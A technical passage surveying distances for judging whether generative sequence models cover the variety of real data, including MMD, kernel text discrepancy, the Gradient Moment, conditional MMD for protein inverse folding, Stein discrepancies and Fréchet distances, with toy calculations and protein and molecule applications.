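In theory, a language model's last hidden state keeps all the information in the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, the map from texts to last states is injective, meaning that any two different texts within the model's length limit have different last states. The theorem covers left-to-right transformers, the standard architecture for language models, if their components are smooth enough (real-analytic), their initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, and training takes finitely many steps of gradient descent.

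The proof treats the squared distance between the last states of two different texts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two texts, such as weights that make the model copy the first token on which they differ. Random initial weights therefore separate the texts with probability one. Training preserves this result, because a gradient step can't turn a set of positive volume into one of zero volume. The number of possible texts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

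Exceptions include two tokens with exactly the same input vector, and quantization, which rounds the model's numbers coarsely. But in billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two states within 10⁻⁶ of each other, their threshold for a collision.

If T gives every text its own point, the data-processing inequality becomes an equality, and P_T and Q_T are exactly as far apart as P and Q. But counting is then useless again, because no two texts share a point. A usable distance has to treat nearby points as similar, so missing a mode that lies very close to another one barely changes the distance.

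For example, let T be an injective map that sends AAA to 0, CCC to 0.001 and BBB to 1. A simple transport distance multiplies the probability that has to move by how far it moves. If a model replaces CCC, which has probability 0.2, with AAA, the distance is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. If it replaces CCC with BBB, the distance is about 0.2, although the model has lost the same string. In a sample of 1,000 strings, chance typically changes the share of BBB by 0.014. This adds about 0.014 to the distance, seventy times as much as replacing CCC with AAA. Reducing this noise to 0.0002 would take about five million strings.

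The experiment by He and colleagues probably shows this effect in real text. Paragraphs with random tokens at the start almost certainly had different last states from the originals, yet the MAUVE score barely changed. The information can also be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm reconstructs a text exactly from its hidden states, but it needs the states at all positions. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

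A distance can miss the difference between two distributions even when the points are well separated. If T sends AAA, BBB and CCC to 1, 2 and 3, the average under P is 1.7. A model that writes AAA 65% of the time, CCC 35% of the time and never BBB has the same average, so a distance that compares only averages would be zero.

Kornhardt and colleagues avoid this problem because SOL compares whole distributions. They prove that, if the encoder is injective, SOL's exact value is zero only for identical collections of texts. They note that this isn't guaranteed for the estimate computed in practice. Their proof also assumes that each state depends only on earlier tokens, so it doesn't cover Dream, the encoder they recommend.

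### Changing the encoder changes the ranking

Franca and Tong tested whether the choice of encoder or of distance affects the ranking of generators more. They took twelve trained models and their four training-free samplers, encoded 1,024 texts from each with five encoders, and reduced every representation to 128 dimensions. For each encoder, they ranked the sixteen generators by MAUVE, a Fréchet distance, an energy distance and a kernel distance. The four rankings for a given encoder were nearly identical, with rank correlations between 0.922 and 0.997. Changing the encoder moved several trained models many places in the ranking, including ELF-M, which fell from second to ninth.

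The agreement between distances may be somewhat inflated. The four training-free samplers are so bad that most distances rank them near the bottom, which raises any rank correlation. All four distances also came from the same texts and reduced vectors, so they shared sampling errors. Still, a paper that reports four distances from one encoder provides much less independent evidence than it seems to.

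Encoders give different distances because they discard different information. Developers train text-embedding models for search, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 1% of the words in each text, the squared distance rose by 46% with GPT-2-large but by only 2% to 6% with three text-embedding models. They consider the weak response a defect, because a good distance should respond to small corruptions. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) is more favourable to discarding some information. In its experiments, clusters of embeddings were sensitive to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes, and it conjectures that this makes them better suited to ranking strong models.

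The right view depends on what the modes are. Insensitivity to wording is useful for checking whether a model covers every topic, because it groups texts on the same topic together. But it could hide a missing mode if the modes are writing styles.

Human ratings can't settle which encoder to use for measuring coverage. SOL's ranking of eight versions of GPT-2 agreed better with human judgements of how human-like the texts were when the encoder was Dream (rank correlation 0.952) than when it was GPT-2-large (0.881). But the raters compared individual texts, so their judgements are weak evidence about what a model never writes. Franca and Tong recommend combining distances built on fundamentally different representations. This helps if at least one representation clearly separates the missing mode from the modes that replaced it.

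## Kernel distances

If a model reproduces the data perfectly, a generated text is on average as similar to a real text as two real texts are to each other. Kernel distances check this using only similarities between pairs of texts. The best known is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and several newer distances are MMDs with different kernels.

### Mean embeddings and MMD

A kernel is a symmetric similarity score k(x, y) for two sequences. It must also satisfy a second condition: for any sequences x₁, …, x_n and real numbers c₁, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs i and j is never negative. These two properties guarantee that every sequence x has a feature vector φ(x), possibly infinitely long, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). We never have to write these vectors down, because k(x, y) gives their inner products directly.

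The mean embedding of P is the average feature vector of the real sequences. It also defines a function, μ_P(t) = Σ P(x) k(x, t), which gives the average similarity between a sequence t and the real data. MMD is the length of the difference between the mean embeddings of P and Q. Its square contains only average similarities:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here E means the average, X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q.

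The simplest kernel is exact match, which equals 1 for identical sequences and 0 otherwise. For the toy model that dropped CCC and gave its probability to AAA, two real strings match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, two generated strings with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and a real and a generated string with probability 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44. MMD² is 0.38 + 0.58 − 0.88 = 0.08. With this kernel, MMD² equals the sum of the squared differences in probability, 0.2² + 0² + 0.2², so dropping a mode that makes up 1% of the data adds very little.

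The difference μ_P − μ_Q, called the witness function, shows where the two distributions differ. In the toy case it is −0.2 at AAA, 0 at BBB and 0.2 at CCC, so it is highest at the missing string. An evaluator can compute it for every real text in a sample and read the texts with the highest values. Glaser and colleagues suggest using witness functions to find which features of real proteins a model fails to reproduce.

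### Estimating MMD from two samples

Given real texts x₁, …, x_n and generated texts y₁, …, y_m, the standard estimate replaces each of the three averages with an average over pairs in the samples:

estimate = average of k(x_i, x_j) over i ≠ j
 + average of k(y_i, y_j) over i ≠ j
 − 2 × average of k(x_i, y_j) over all i and j

The first two averages leave out pairs of a text with itself. Under exact match, such a pair always has the highest possible similarity, so including it would make each sample look less varied than its source. Without these pairs the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples is the true MMD².

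Suppose we draw ten strings from each toy distribution and the sample proportions happen to match the true probabilities exactly: five AAA, three BBB and two CCC from the data, and seven AAA and three BBB from the model.

| Pairs | Matching pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real with real | 28 of 90 | 0.311 |
| Generated with generated | 48 of 90 | 0.533 |
| Real with generated | 44 of 100 | 0.440 |

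The estimate is 0.311 + 0.533 − 0.880 = −0.036, although the true value is 0.08 and the samples have perfect proportions. Samples of ten usually deviate from their distributions by chance, which makes them look further apart than P and Q are. Leaving out the self-pairs corrects for the typical deviation, but these two samples don't deviate, so the correction makes the estimate too low. Another draw might contain four AAA, three BBB and three CCC from the data, and eight AAA and two BBB from the model, giving an estimate of 0.151.

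Negative estimates are normal when P and Q are close or the samples are small. Jiang and colleagues report them unchanged, since replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards. But a negative value can also come from a mistake. Comparing the ten real strings with themselves gives −0.138, because the two samples are no longer independent. Copying a file of generated texts to make it longer is also a mistake, because it raises the estimate without adding information. Duplicates that the model produces have to stay in the sample, because they are part of Q.

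### The permutation test

An estimate of 0.151 or 0.02 means little until we know how much it would vary by chance. The permutation test answers this by simulating the case where P and Q are the same. It pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the estimate. If the labels "real" and "generated" make no difference, the original estimate should look like one of these random ones. After B random splits, the p-value is

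p = (1 + number of splits with an estimate at least as high as the original) / (B + 1)

With 99 splits, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.01.

For the first pair of toy samples, we can check all 184,756 ways to divide the 20 strings into two groups of ten, and 80% of them give an estimate of at least −0.036. The test therefore gives no evidence of a difference, even though the model has lost a string that makes up a fifth of the data. With a hundred strings in each sample and the same proportions, fewer than 1% of the splits give an estimate as high as the original, which is clear evidence of the loss.

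A low p-value shows that the distributions differ, but not by how much. Every real model is imperfect, so the test will usually reject it if the sample is large enough. The test also assumes that the texts are independent. If a sample contains several excerpts from the same article, the evaluator should keep them together when randomly splitting the texts into groups. The test can't establish whether one model is better than another, because the random splits show how much the score varies when P = Q, not how uncertain the gap between two models' scores is. To estimate that uncertainty, Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating the generation runs. They also compare a second real sample with the reference sample to show what score real text gets.

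### Characteristic kernels and bandwidth

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. The exact-match kernel is characteristic for the toy data. The linear kernel multiplies the numbers that represent two texts, or takes the dot product if they are vectors. It is not characteristic, because its MMD compares only the average representation under P with the average under Q.

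The model from the previous section that never writes BBB, with the strings represented by 1, 2 and 3, therefore has a linear MMD of zero. The Gaussian kernel solves this problem:

k(x, y) = exp (−‖T(x) − T(y)‖² / 2σ²)

where T(x) is the representation of x. This kernel is characteristic for distributions of vectors, so it can detect any difference that T preserves. The bandwidth σ sets how close two texts have to be to count as similar, and it strongly affects the result:

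| Bandwidth σ | MMD² for the model without BBB |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.000007 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, the kernel is practically the same as exact match. That works for three strings but not for real texts, which almost never repeat. The similarities between different texts would all be close to zero, so the estimate would also be close to zero for any model that doesn't repeat itself. At a bandwidth of 10, every text is similar to every other, and the MMD depends almost entirely on the averages. The kernel is still characteristic, but a distance of 0.000007 is too small to detect with any realistic sample.

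A common choice of bandwidth is the median distance between texts in the pooled sample. This matches the overall spread of the data, which may be much larger than the distance between two modes. For example, if recipes and football reports are far apart but two kinds of recipe are close together, this bandwidth can hide the loss of one kind of recipe.

The energy distance avoids this choice by using distances instead of similarities:

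energy distance = 2 E d(X, Y) − E d(X, X′) − E d(Y, Y′)

If identical toy strings have distance 0 and different ones distance 1, this gives 2 × 0.56 − 0.62 − 0.42 = 0.08, the same as before, because the energy distance is, up to a constant factor, a squared MMD with a kernel made from the distance d. With straight-line distance between vectors, the energy distance is zero only for identical distributions, provided that their average distances are finite. This relationship may partly explain why an energy distance and a kernel distance ranked generators almost identically in Franca and Tong's comparison of encoders.

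### Kernel Text Discrepancy

Jiang and colleagues designed Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD) to compare generated texts with real ones. It is the unbiased estimate of MMD² with a particular kernel, which they build as follows:

1. They represent each text by the slice averages of its projected GPT-2-large states and by its last state, as described in the previous section. If a text had four tokens with the values 3, 1, 6 and 2 along one direction, two slices would give 1.5 and 4.5. Texts of any length therefore get the same number of values.
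2. They rescale the last state to length 1, and divide both parts by their typical distances in a separate set of real texts before weighting them.
3. They apply a Gaussian kernel to the combined vectors. The bandwidth is half the median distance between the texts in the separate set.

Two texts at the median distance have a similarity of e⁻², or 0.135, and two texts at half that distance have a similarity of 0.61. A typical pair of real texts therefore has a low similarity. If a model always writes the same text, however, the similarity between its outputs is 1, which explains why Jiang and colleagues measured a KTD of 1.020 for one repeated text.

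Since the two parts of the representation have opposite positional biases, combining them may treat positions more evenly than either part alone. Choosing the scales and bandwidth on separate real texts keeps different models' scores comparable. If the evaluator set them anew for each model, the scores would come from different kernels.

### The Gradient Moment

A language model's training gradient can also supply features. For a given text, this gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, and it shows how to change the weights to make the text more probable. When training has converged, the gradients average to zero over the training data. If the average gradient over generated texts is far from zero, the generated texts differ from the training data in some way that the model could learn.

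Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Tokens*, turned this into a score called the Gradient Moment:

Gradient Moment = ‖ E_Q ∇ log R(x) − E_P ∇ log R(x) ‖²

where R is the reference model, GPT-2 in their experiments, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. They subtract the average gradient over real data because GPT-2 learned from other texts than the ones used in the comparison, so its average gradient on the real texts isn't exactly zero.

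The Gradient Moment is a squared MMD whose kernel is the inner product of two texts' gradients. In the toy case, suppose the reference model has one adjustable number for each string and converts these numbers into probabilities r with a softmax. The gradient for AAA is then (1 − r_AAA, −r_BBB, −r_CCC). The average gradient is P − r over real data and Q − r over generated data, so the difference is Q − P for any r. Its squared length is 0.08, the same as with the exact-match kernel. GPT-2 is less precise as the reference model because it has no separate weight for each text or topic.

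Squaring a noisy difference would add the noise to the score, so Hoogeboom and colleagues use two independent pairs of batches. They subtract the real batch's average gradient from the generated batch's in each pair, then take the inner product of the two differences. The errors in the two differences are independent, so they cancel on average. Like the unbiased MMD estimate, the result can be negative, and they average it over many batches.

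They used the score to judge fast versions of diffusion models. Their training method, called D-MMD, teaches a model to generate text in fewer steps. (Here "MMD" stands for moment matching distillation.) On OpenWebText, the results included these:

| Source | Steps | Generative perplexity | Within-text entropy | Gradient Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | – | 15.4 | 5.44 | 0.000 |
| Original masked model | 256 | 22.5 | 5.13 | 0.275 |
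| D-MMD version | 16 | 17.2 | 5.00 | 0.236 |
| D-MMD version | 4 | 20.3 | 4.60 | 0.820 |

The four-step version has a better generative perplexity than the original, but its Gradient Moment is three times as high. Its low entropy suggests that the Gradient Moment ranks the two versions correctly. When Hoogeboom and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, generative perplexity kept improving, but the Gradient Moment eventually got worse.

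Still, the Gradient Moment compares only averages, so it is not characteristic. The argument that three texts can match any two average scores applies here too, but there is one average for each model weight, and even the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. A collapsed distribution may therefore need up to about 124 million texts to match every average, so this weakness is much less serious than it is in generative perplexity and entropy.

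The bigger problem for measuring mode coverage is that improvements in quality can outweigh losses of variety in the score. The original 256-step model had a Gradient Moment of 0.672 with pure sampling. Top-p sampling with p = 0.85 lowered it to 0.275, even though it removes tokens that real texts contain. The gain from avoiding implausible tokens was evidently larger than the loss of variety, but the score doesn't show how large that loss was.

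### Comparing models that respond to an input

Many sequence models generate sequences for a given input. An inverse folding model, for example, takes the three-dimensional structure of a protein and generates amino-acid sequences that should fold into it. A data set usually has only one real sequence for each structure, so researchers can't compare the real and generated distributions one structure at a time.

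Glaser and colleagues solved this with the augmented conditional MMD (ACMMD). For a real structure X, its real sequence Y, and a sequence Ỹ that the model generates for X, ACMMD is the MMD between the distributions of (X, Y) and (X, Ỹ). Because both pairs contain the same structure, these distributions are equal only if the model's distribution of sequences matches the real one for almost every structure. With universal kernels for structures and sequences, ACMMD is zero only in that case.

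To estimate its square, they compute the following number for every two proteins i and j, and average the results:

k(x_i, x_j) × [k(y_i, y_j) + k(ỹ_i, ỹ_j) − k(y_i, ỹ_j) − k(ỹ_i, y_j)]

The bracketed term compares real and generated sequences in the style of MMD. The factor in front gives more weight to proteins with similar structures, so the method pools evidence from related structures. If this factor were always 1, the formula would compare only the overall collections of sequences, and a model could pass by generating good sequences for the wrong structures.

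The significance test is based on swapping a protein's real and generated sequences, which reverses the sign of the bracket. If the model is perfect, such swaps don't change the distribution of the estimate, so random sign changes show how large the estimate can get by chance.

Glaser and colleagues first tried ACMMD on an artificial language. The input is a number p between 0.3 and 0.5. At each step, the process writes A with probability p, B with probability p, or stops. The model does the same, except that at the first step it moves probability Δp from A to B, which makes strings beginning with A too rare. The researchers proved that with a kernel based on the number of differing positions, ACMMD equals a constant times |Δp|. In simulations, the test rejected a perfect model about 5% of the time, as intended, and detected imperfect models more often as the shift or the sample grew.

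They then tested ProteinMPNN, a popular inverse folding model, on 17,540 structures. Their kernels compare average embeddings from two neural networks, ESM-2 for sequences and Gearnet for structures. Nobody has proved that these kernels are universal, so an ACMMD of zero would not guarantee a perfect fit. But at a temperature of 1, the estimated squared ACMMD was clearly above zero, at 0.0916 with a p-value below 0.01.

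Lowering the temperature improved the fit down to 0.4, which is above the 0.1 to 0.3 that the model's documentation suggests. Below 0.4 the fit got slightly worse, but the model's reliability kept improving. A model is reliable if the real sequences, taken across all the structures for which it predicts a given distribution, follow that distribution, so a cautious model can be reliable without being accurate.

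A lower temperature makes ProteinMPNN's output less varied but brings it closer to the data, probably because at a temperature of 1 the model produces too many unrealistic sequences, such as long runs of the amino acid alanine. Glaser and colleagues point out that the extra variety at high temperatures may not match the variety in the data. The best temperature for ACMMD is therefore a compromise between quality and coverage, and some kinds of real sequence may have become too rare at 0.4.

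The fit also varied between protein families. It was best for homeodomain-like proteins at a temperature of 1, and for immunoglobulins, the family that includes antibodies, at low temperatures. Most of an immunoglobulin is a stable framework, but antibody designers care most about a few variable loops. ACMMD averages over the whole sequence, so a good score doesn't show that the model covers the variety of those loops.

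### Stein discrepancies

All the distances so far need samples from the model. Some models are slow to sample from, but we can compute the probability of any sequence up to an unknown constant factor. Kernelised Stein discrepancies need only these unnormalised probabilities and a sample of real data.

They use functions whose average under Q is known to be zero. Take strings of the letters A and B, and let x′ be the string x with the letter at one chosen position flipped. For any function f, define

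(Sf)(x) = f(x′) − (Q(x′)/Q(x)) f(x)

Under Q, the average of Sf is Σ Q(x) f(x′) − Σ Q(x′) f(x), which is zero because both sums contain the same terms in a different order. If the average of Sf over real data is not zero, the data don't come from Q. The Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over functions f, one for each position, whose combined size in the kernel's function space is at most 1. The unknown constant in Q cancels in the ratio Q(x′)/Q(x).

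For larger alphabets, the operation replaces a symbol with the next one in a fixed order. The method divides by Q(x), so every string must have positive probability, which rules out top-p sampling. It also doesn't suit most diffusion language models, because their output probabilities are hard to compute even up to a constant.

Early versions of the kernelized Stein discrepancy handled only sequences of a fixed length. *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models* (2023) extends them to texts of different lengths, and *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Biological Sequences* (2023) does the same for proteins and other biological sequences. Amin, Weinstein and Marks also proposed, in an earlier workshop paper, *Kernelized Stein Discrepancies for Biological Sequences* (2022), using the discrepancy to choose a small, representative set of a model's sequences for laboratory testing.

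The approach now has a conditional version. *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Matteucci and Kalinke, 2026) compares it with an MMD test on protein angles and on orderings of six items. The two tests did about equally well when the model was wrong everywhere, but the Stein test detected the error more often when the model was wrong in only 20% of cases. On the orderings, the MMD test barely detected this smaller error at all. These results are not a direct comparison with ACMMD, because the MMD test split the data in half and used each half for only one side of the comparison, while ACMMD uses every protein on both sides. The experiments also used distributions with a single peak, so they did not test the main objection to Stein methods.

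### Modes with the wrong weights

The objection is that a Stein discrepancy can be close to zero when a model reproduces every mode correctly but gives the modes the wrong probabilities. We can see this by writing the average of Sf over real data as

Σ f(x) [P(x′) − P(x) Q(x′)/Q(x)]

The bracket is zero if the model has the right ratio between the probabilities of x and its neighbour x′, and only these ratios matter. Two modes that are far apart are connected only through the unlikely strings between them, so all the evidence about the modes' relative weights comes from those strings.

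Suppose the real data consist of three-letter strings, half from a mode around AAA and half from a mode around BBB. In each mode, 97% of the strings are the pure one, and each of its three neighbours makes up 1%. A model reproduces both modes but gives the AAA mode 90% of the probability and the BBB mode 10%. With the exact-match kernel, the squared distances are:

| Share of each neighbouring string within its mode | MMD² | Squared Stein discrepancy |
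|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.0097 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.0001 |

As the strings between the modes become rarer, the Stein discrepancy approaches zero while MMD² stays large, though their scales are not directly comparable.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, showed for continuous data that these methods can miss errors in the weights of isolated modes. The methods use the slope of the log-density, known as the score. Near an isolated mode, the density is roughly the mode's weight times its shape. Taking the logarithm turns the weight into an added constant, which doesn't affect the slope. In one of their examples, the data came equally from two well-separated bell curves, and the model gave one of them a weight of 0.1%. The Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the scores, was 0.00000076.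 A Stein discrepancy with suitably scaled test functions can't exceed the square root of twice that number, or about 0.001. Trying two kinds of kernel with five bandwidths each didn't help.

These examples are continuous, but the problem also occurs with counts. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) mixed two Poisson distributions. When the two overlapped, a discrete version of the Fisher divergence identified the right mixture. When they were well separated, the divergence was almost the same for every mixture. Natural text may be even harder, because replacing a word with an arbitrary one usually produces nonsense, so most texts have only improbable neighbours.

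The Stein discrepancy can still detect some missing modes. If the model has no peak where a real mode lies, its probability ratios there are wrong, and the discrepancy is large. It is harder to detect the problem in a model that can write good recipes but almost never starts one. Language models can easily fail this way, since the first few words they generate set the topic for the rest. An MMD test would detect the shortage of recipes in a large enough sample if its kernel distinguishes recipes from other texts.

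Wenliang and Kanagawa tried to fix this by adding noise to the data and flattening the model's distribution to match, so that the modes overlap. This made the discrepancy more sensitive to the weights, but it still couldn't reliably identify the correct 50% share. The modified score also misses some simple differences, such as a bell curve with the wrong width. Diffusion models, which learn scores at many noise levels, may do better. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports success. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) warns that the problem may persist when training averages over all noise levels. Both papers study training models rather than testing them.

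*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) suggests a more direct solution, which is to divide the data into clusters, fit a model to each one, and set the weights by counting the data points in each cluster. An evaluator can similarly count the real and generated sequences in each cluster. This does require samples from the model, and the clusters have to match the modes.

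## Fréchet and optimal transport distances

A Gaussian kernel treats all texts separated by much more than its bandwidth as equally dissimilar. It can show that a mode is missing, but not how far the texts that replaced it are from the lost ones. Optimal transport distances measure this directly, as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

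### Moving probability

A transport plan π specifies how much probability, π(x, y), moves from each real sequence x to each generated sequence y. The amounts leaving x must add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at y must add up to Q(y). Given a distance d between sequences, the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W₁(P, Q) = min Σ π(x, y) d(x, y)

For the toy model that dropped CCC and gave its probability to AAA, we can compare strings using the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where they differ. The optimal plan leaves the shared probability in place and moves 0.2 from CCC to AAA. All three letters change, so the transport distance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Moving 0.2 from CCC to BBB and 0.2 from BBB to AAA is also a valid plan, but its total is 1.2. If the model had given CCC's probability to CCA instead, the transport distance would be only 0.2, although the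 total variation is 0.2 in both cases.

The Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂, squares the distances before summing the costs, then takes the square root of the total. In the toy case this gives √(0.2 × 9), or 1.34. For real texts, evaluators usually replace the Hamming distance with the straight-line distance between representations.

### The Fréchet distance

W₂ has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian (bell curves, in any number of dimensions). Let X and Y be the feature vectors of a real and a generated text, with means μ_P and μ_Q and covariance matrices A and B. Under any transport plan, the average squared distance is

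E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr A + Tr B − 2 Tr C

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and C is the covariance between X and Y under the plan. Only C depends on the plan, so the cheapest plan makes Tr C as large as possible. Since A, B and C together must form a valid covariance matrix, Tr C can't exceed Tr (A^½ B A^½)^½. Gaussians can reach this limit, which gives

Fréchet distance = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr (A + B − 2 (A^½ B A^½)^½)

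With one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Most papers report this squared form, but some, including *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, take the square root.

Evaluators apply the formula to any features by computing their means and covariances. If the features aren't Gaussian, the upper bound on Tr C still holds but may not be attainable. The exact Fréchet distance is therefore never larger than the true squared W₂, and it can be much smaller.

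The method became standard for images in 2017 as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses 2,048 features from the Inception image classifier. *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018) applied the method to text with a sentence encoder, and *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* used features from the language model BERT. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used a Fréchet distance to choose its best models. It found that sentence length could distort the distance, so it matched the lengths of generated and real sentences.

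In chemistry, where models often write molecules as strings, *Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (2018) took the features from ChemNet, a network that predicts biological activity. *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* (2026) still used this distance, requesting 25,000 molecules per run and comparing the valid ones with 176,225 real ones.

### Different modes, same mean and variance

Suppose the data have three equally common modes, represented by the numbers −√1.5, 0 and √1.5. A model produces only two modes, at −1 and 1, equally often.

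| | Modes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0 | (1.5 + 0 + 1.5)/3 = 1 |
| Q | −1, 1 | 0 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |

The Fréchet distance is exactly zero, although a third of the data lies in a middle mode that the model never produces. The true squared W₂ is 0.37.

This example needs the outer modes to shift slightly. If the model drops the middle mode and leaves the outer ones in place, its variance rises to 1.5 and the Fréchet distance is (√1.5 − 1)² = 0.05. The true squared W₂ is 0.5, ten times as large. The Fréchet formula reflects the wider spread of the features, but not the absence of the middle mode.

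Using more features doesn't remove the problem. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *MIND* that for any distribution of d features, there is a distribution on at most 2d points with the same mean and covariance. The points lie in pairs on either side of the mean, one pair along each principal axis of the data. With Inception's 2,048 features, 4,096 different outputs can be enough for an FID of zero.

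They also tried this in practice, starting with 4,096 copies of one image and changing each copy imperceptibly to push its features towards one of these points. The FID fell to 11.2% of its original value, though all the images still looked the same. A kernel distance (MMD) fell almost as far, to 12.2%, so the attack probably exploited weaknesses in the encoder as well as in the FID formula.

### Small-sample bias

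Even a perfect model has a positive Fréchet distance in practice, because the means and covariances are estimated from samples. With 2,048 features, there are about 2.1 million variances and covariances to estimate. Chen, Li and colleagues proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) that for Gaussian features with P known, the bias can be of order d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of generated samples.

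For example, suppose P is known exactly and has 2,048 independent Gaussian features with variance 1. A perfect model's expected score is about 21 with 50,000 samples and about 223 with 5,000. A second model has the right means, but its features have a standard deviation of 0.95. Its true distance is 2,048 × 0.05², or 5.1, but its expected score with 5,000 samples is about 217. At that sample size, the less varied model has a better expected score than the perfect one because a narrower distribution produces less sampling noise.

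Using the same number of samples for every model is therefore not enough. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) made this point about image models and proposed extrapolating the score to an infinite sample. The main part of the bias is a constant divided by the number of samples, so if N samples are split into groups of N/3 and 2N/3, it is twice as large in the smaller group. Doubling the larger group's estimate and subtracting the smaller group's cancels this part of the bias.

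Chen and colleagues proved that this reduces the required number of samples from the order of d² to d^1.5. With d = 2,048 features, the number falls from about 4 million to 93,000, ignoring constant factors. Their estimator, which uses separate batches of samples to remove further error terms, needs only on the order of d. In some of their tests on images, the ordinary estimate was still noticeably too high at 300,000 samples.

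Extrapolation can't fully correct scores computed from very small samples. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), extrapolating from 150 images removed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample score.

Unequal sample sizes can reverse a comparison. In *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, Özcelik and Grisoni (2025) trained models on molecules that act on three biological targets, then compared these molecules with real ones they had held back. For two of the targets, the Fréchet ChemNet Distance to the training set was smaller for inactive molecules than for active ones, because there were up to ten times as many inactive molecules. For generated molecules, the distance levelled off only above 10,000 designs, or above a million for a model trained on a broader collection. Özcelik and Grisoni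 recommend reporting how the distance changes with the number of designs.

### Protein FID

Faltings, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Protein FID*, used a Fréchet distance to test whether models that generate three-dimensional protein backbones cover the variety of natural proteins. Researchers usually judge these models by designability, the share of generated shapes that some amino-acid sequence should fold into, which is another average of single-sample scores. A recent model, MultiFlow, reaches 99%, while only about three quarters of natural structures pass the same kind of test. A model could also score well without ever producing a beta sheet, a basic building block of proteins.

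Each protein chain is represented by the average of the features that the protein model ESM3 computes along it, reduced from 1,536 numbers to 32. The reference set has 4,991 natural structures, one from each cluster of similar shapes. The reference distribution P therefore gives a rare kind of fold as much weight as a common one, regardless of how often each occurs in nature.

To test whether the distance responds to missing modes, researchers removed the same number of structures from two copies of a set, cluster by cluster from one and at random from the other. The distance rose faster when whole clusters were removed. With CATH, a four-level classification of protein structures, it rose fastest when they removed the broadest classes first. Distances computed with features from another network, GearNet, only partly followed this order.

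FID also agreed fairly well with a transport distance that doesn't use these features or a Gaussian approximation. Faltings and colleagues computed the transport distance by matching structures directly by TM-score, a standard measure of similarity between protein shapes. Across pairs of clusters, the correlation between the two distances was about 0.75.

They then generated 467 structures with each of three models and compared them with 467 natural structures that were newer than the reference set and had little overlap with it. All three models were much further from the reference than the natural structures were, even though the models' samples had the same chain lengths. The gap for MultiFlow was about 1.3 times as large as the gap for natural proteins that AlphaFold 3 refolded without the related sequences it normally uses.

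A Fréchet distance can't tell whether such a gap comes from missing folds or from unrealistic ones, so the other evidence matters:

- The MultiFlow structures that raised the distance most were all large bundles of alpha helices. The ones that lowered it were more varied.
- It took fewer motifs from a catalogue of small recurring structures to describe the generated proteins than the natural ones, so the generated proteins repeated the same motifs more often.
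- When two parts of a natural protein touch, an average of 7.6 helices, strands or similar elements lie between them along the chain. In the three models, the average was 1.9 to 4.0. The medians were closer (3 against 0 to 2), so the models mainly lack contacts between distant parts of the chain.

Together, these results are good evidence that the models under-represent complex folds. They don't show which folds are missing entirely, and 467 samples could easily miss rare ones.

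This was partly due to the sampler. MultiFlow normally generates rotations on a faster schedule than the one used in training, because this improves designability. Restoring the training schedule lowered designability, but moved the Fréchet distance, the variety of motifs and the contacts closer to those of natural proteins.

The ranking of the three models stayed the same with only 50 structures each or only four features, but this doesn't show that the distance could separate two models of similar quality. The researchers fitted the reduction to 32 features separately for each comparison, using both the reference and the evaluated set, so different models' scores don't come from exactly the same representation.

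### Why plain transport needs too many samples

Evaluators could avoid the Gaussian approximation by computing the Wasserstein distance directly between samples. With equal sample sizes, this means pairing each generated text with a real one to minimize the total distance. In high dimensions, however, even the nearest real text is usually far away, so two samples from P can look almost as far apart as samples from different distributions.

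Berthet and colleagues note that with n samples and d features, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many samples. This factor is 1,024 for ten features and has 386 digits for the 1,280 features of GPT-2-large. The exact computation is also slow, because its running time can grow as the cube of the sample size.

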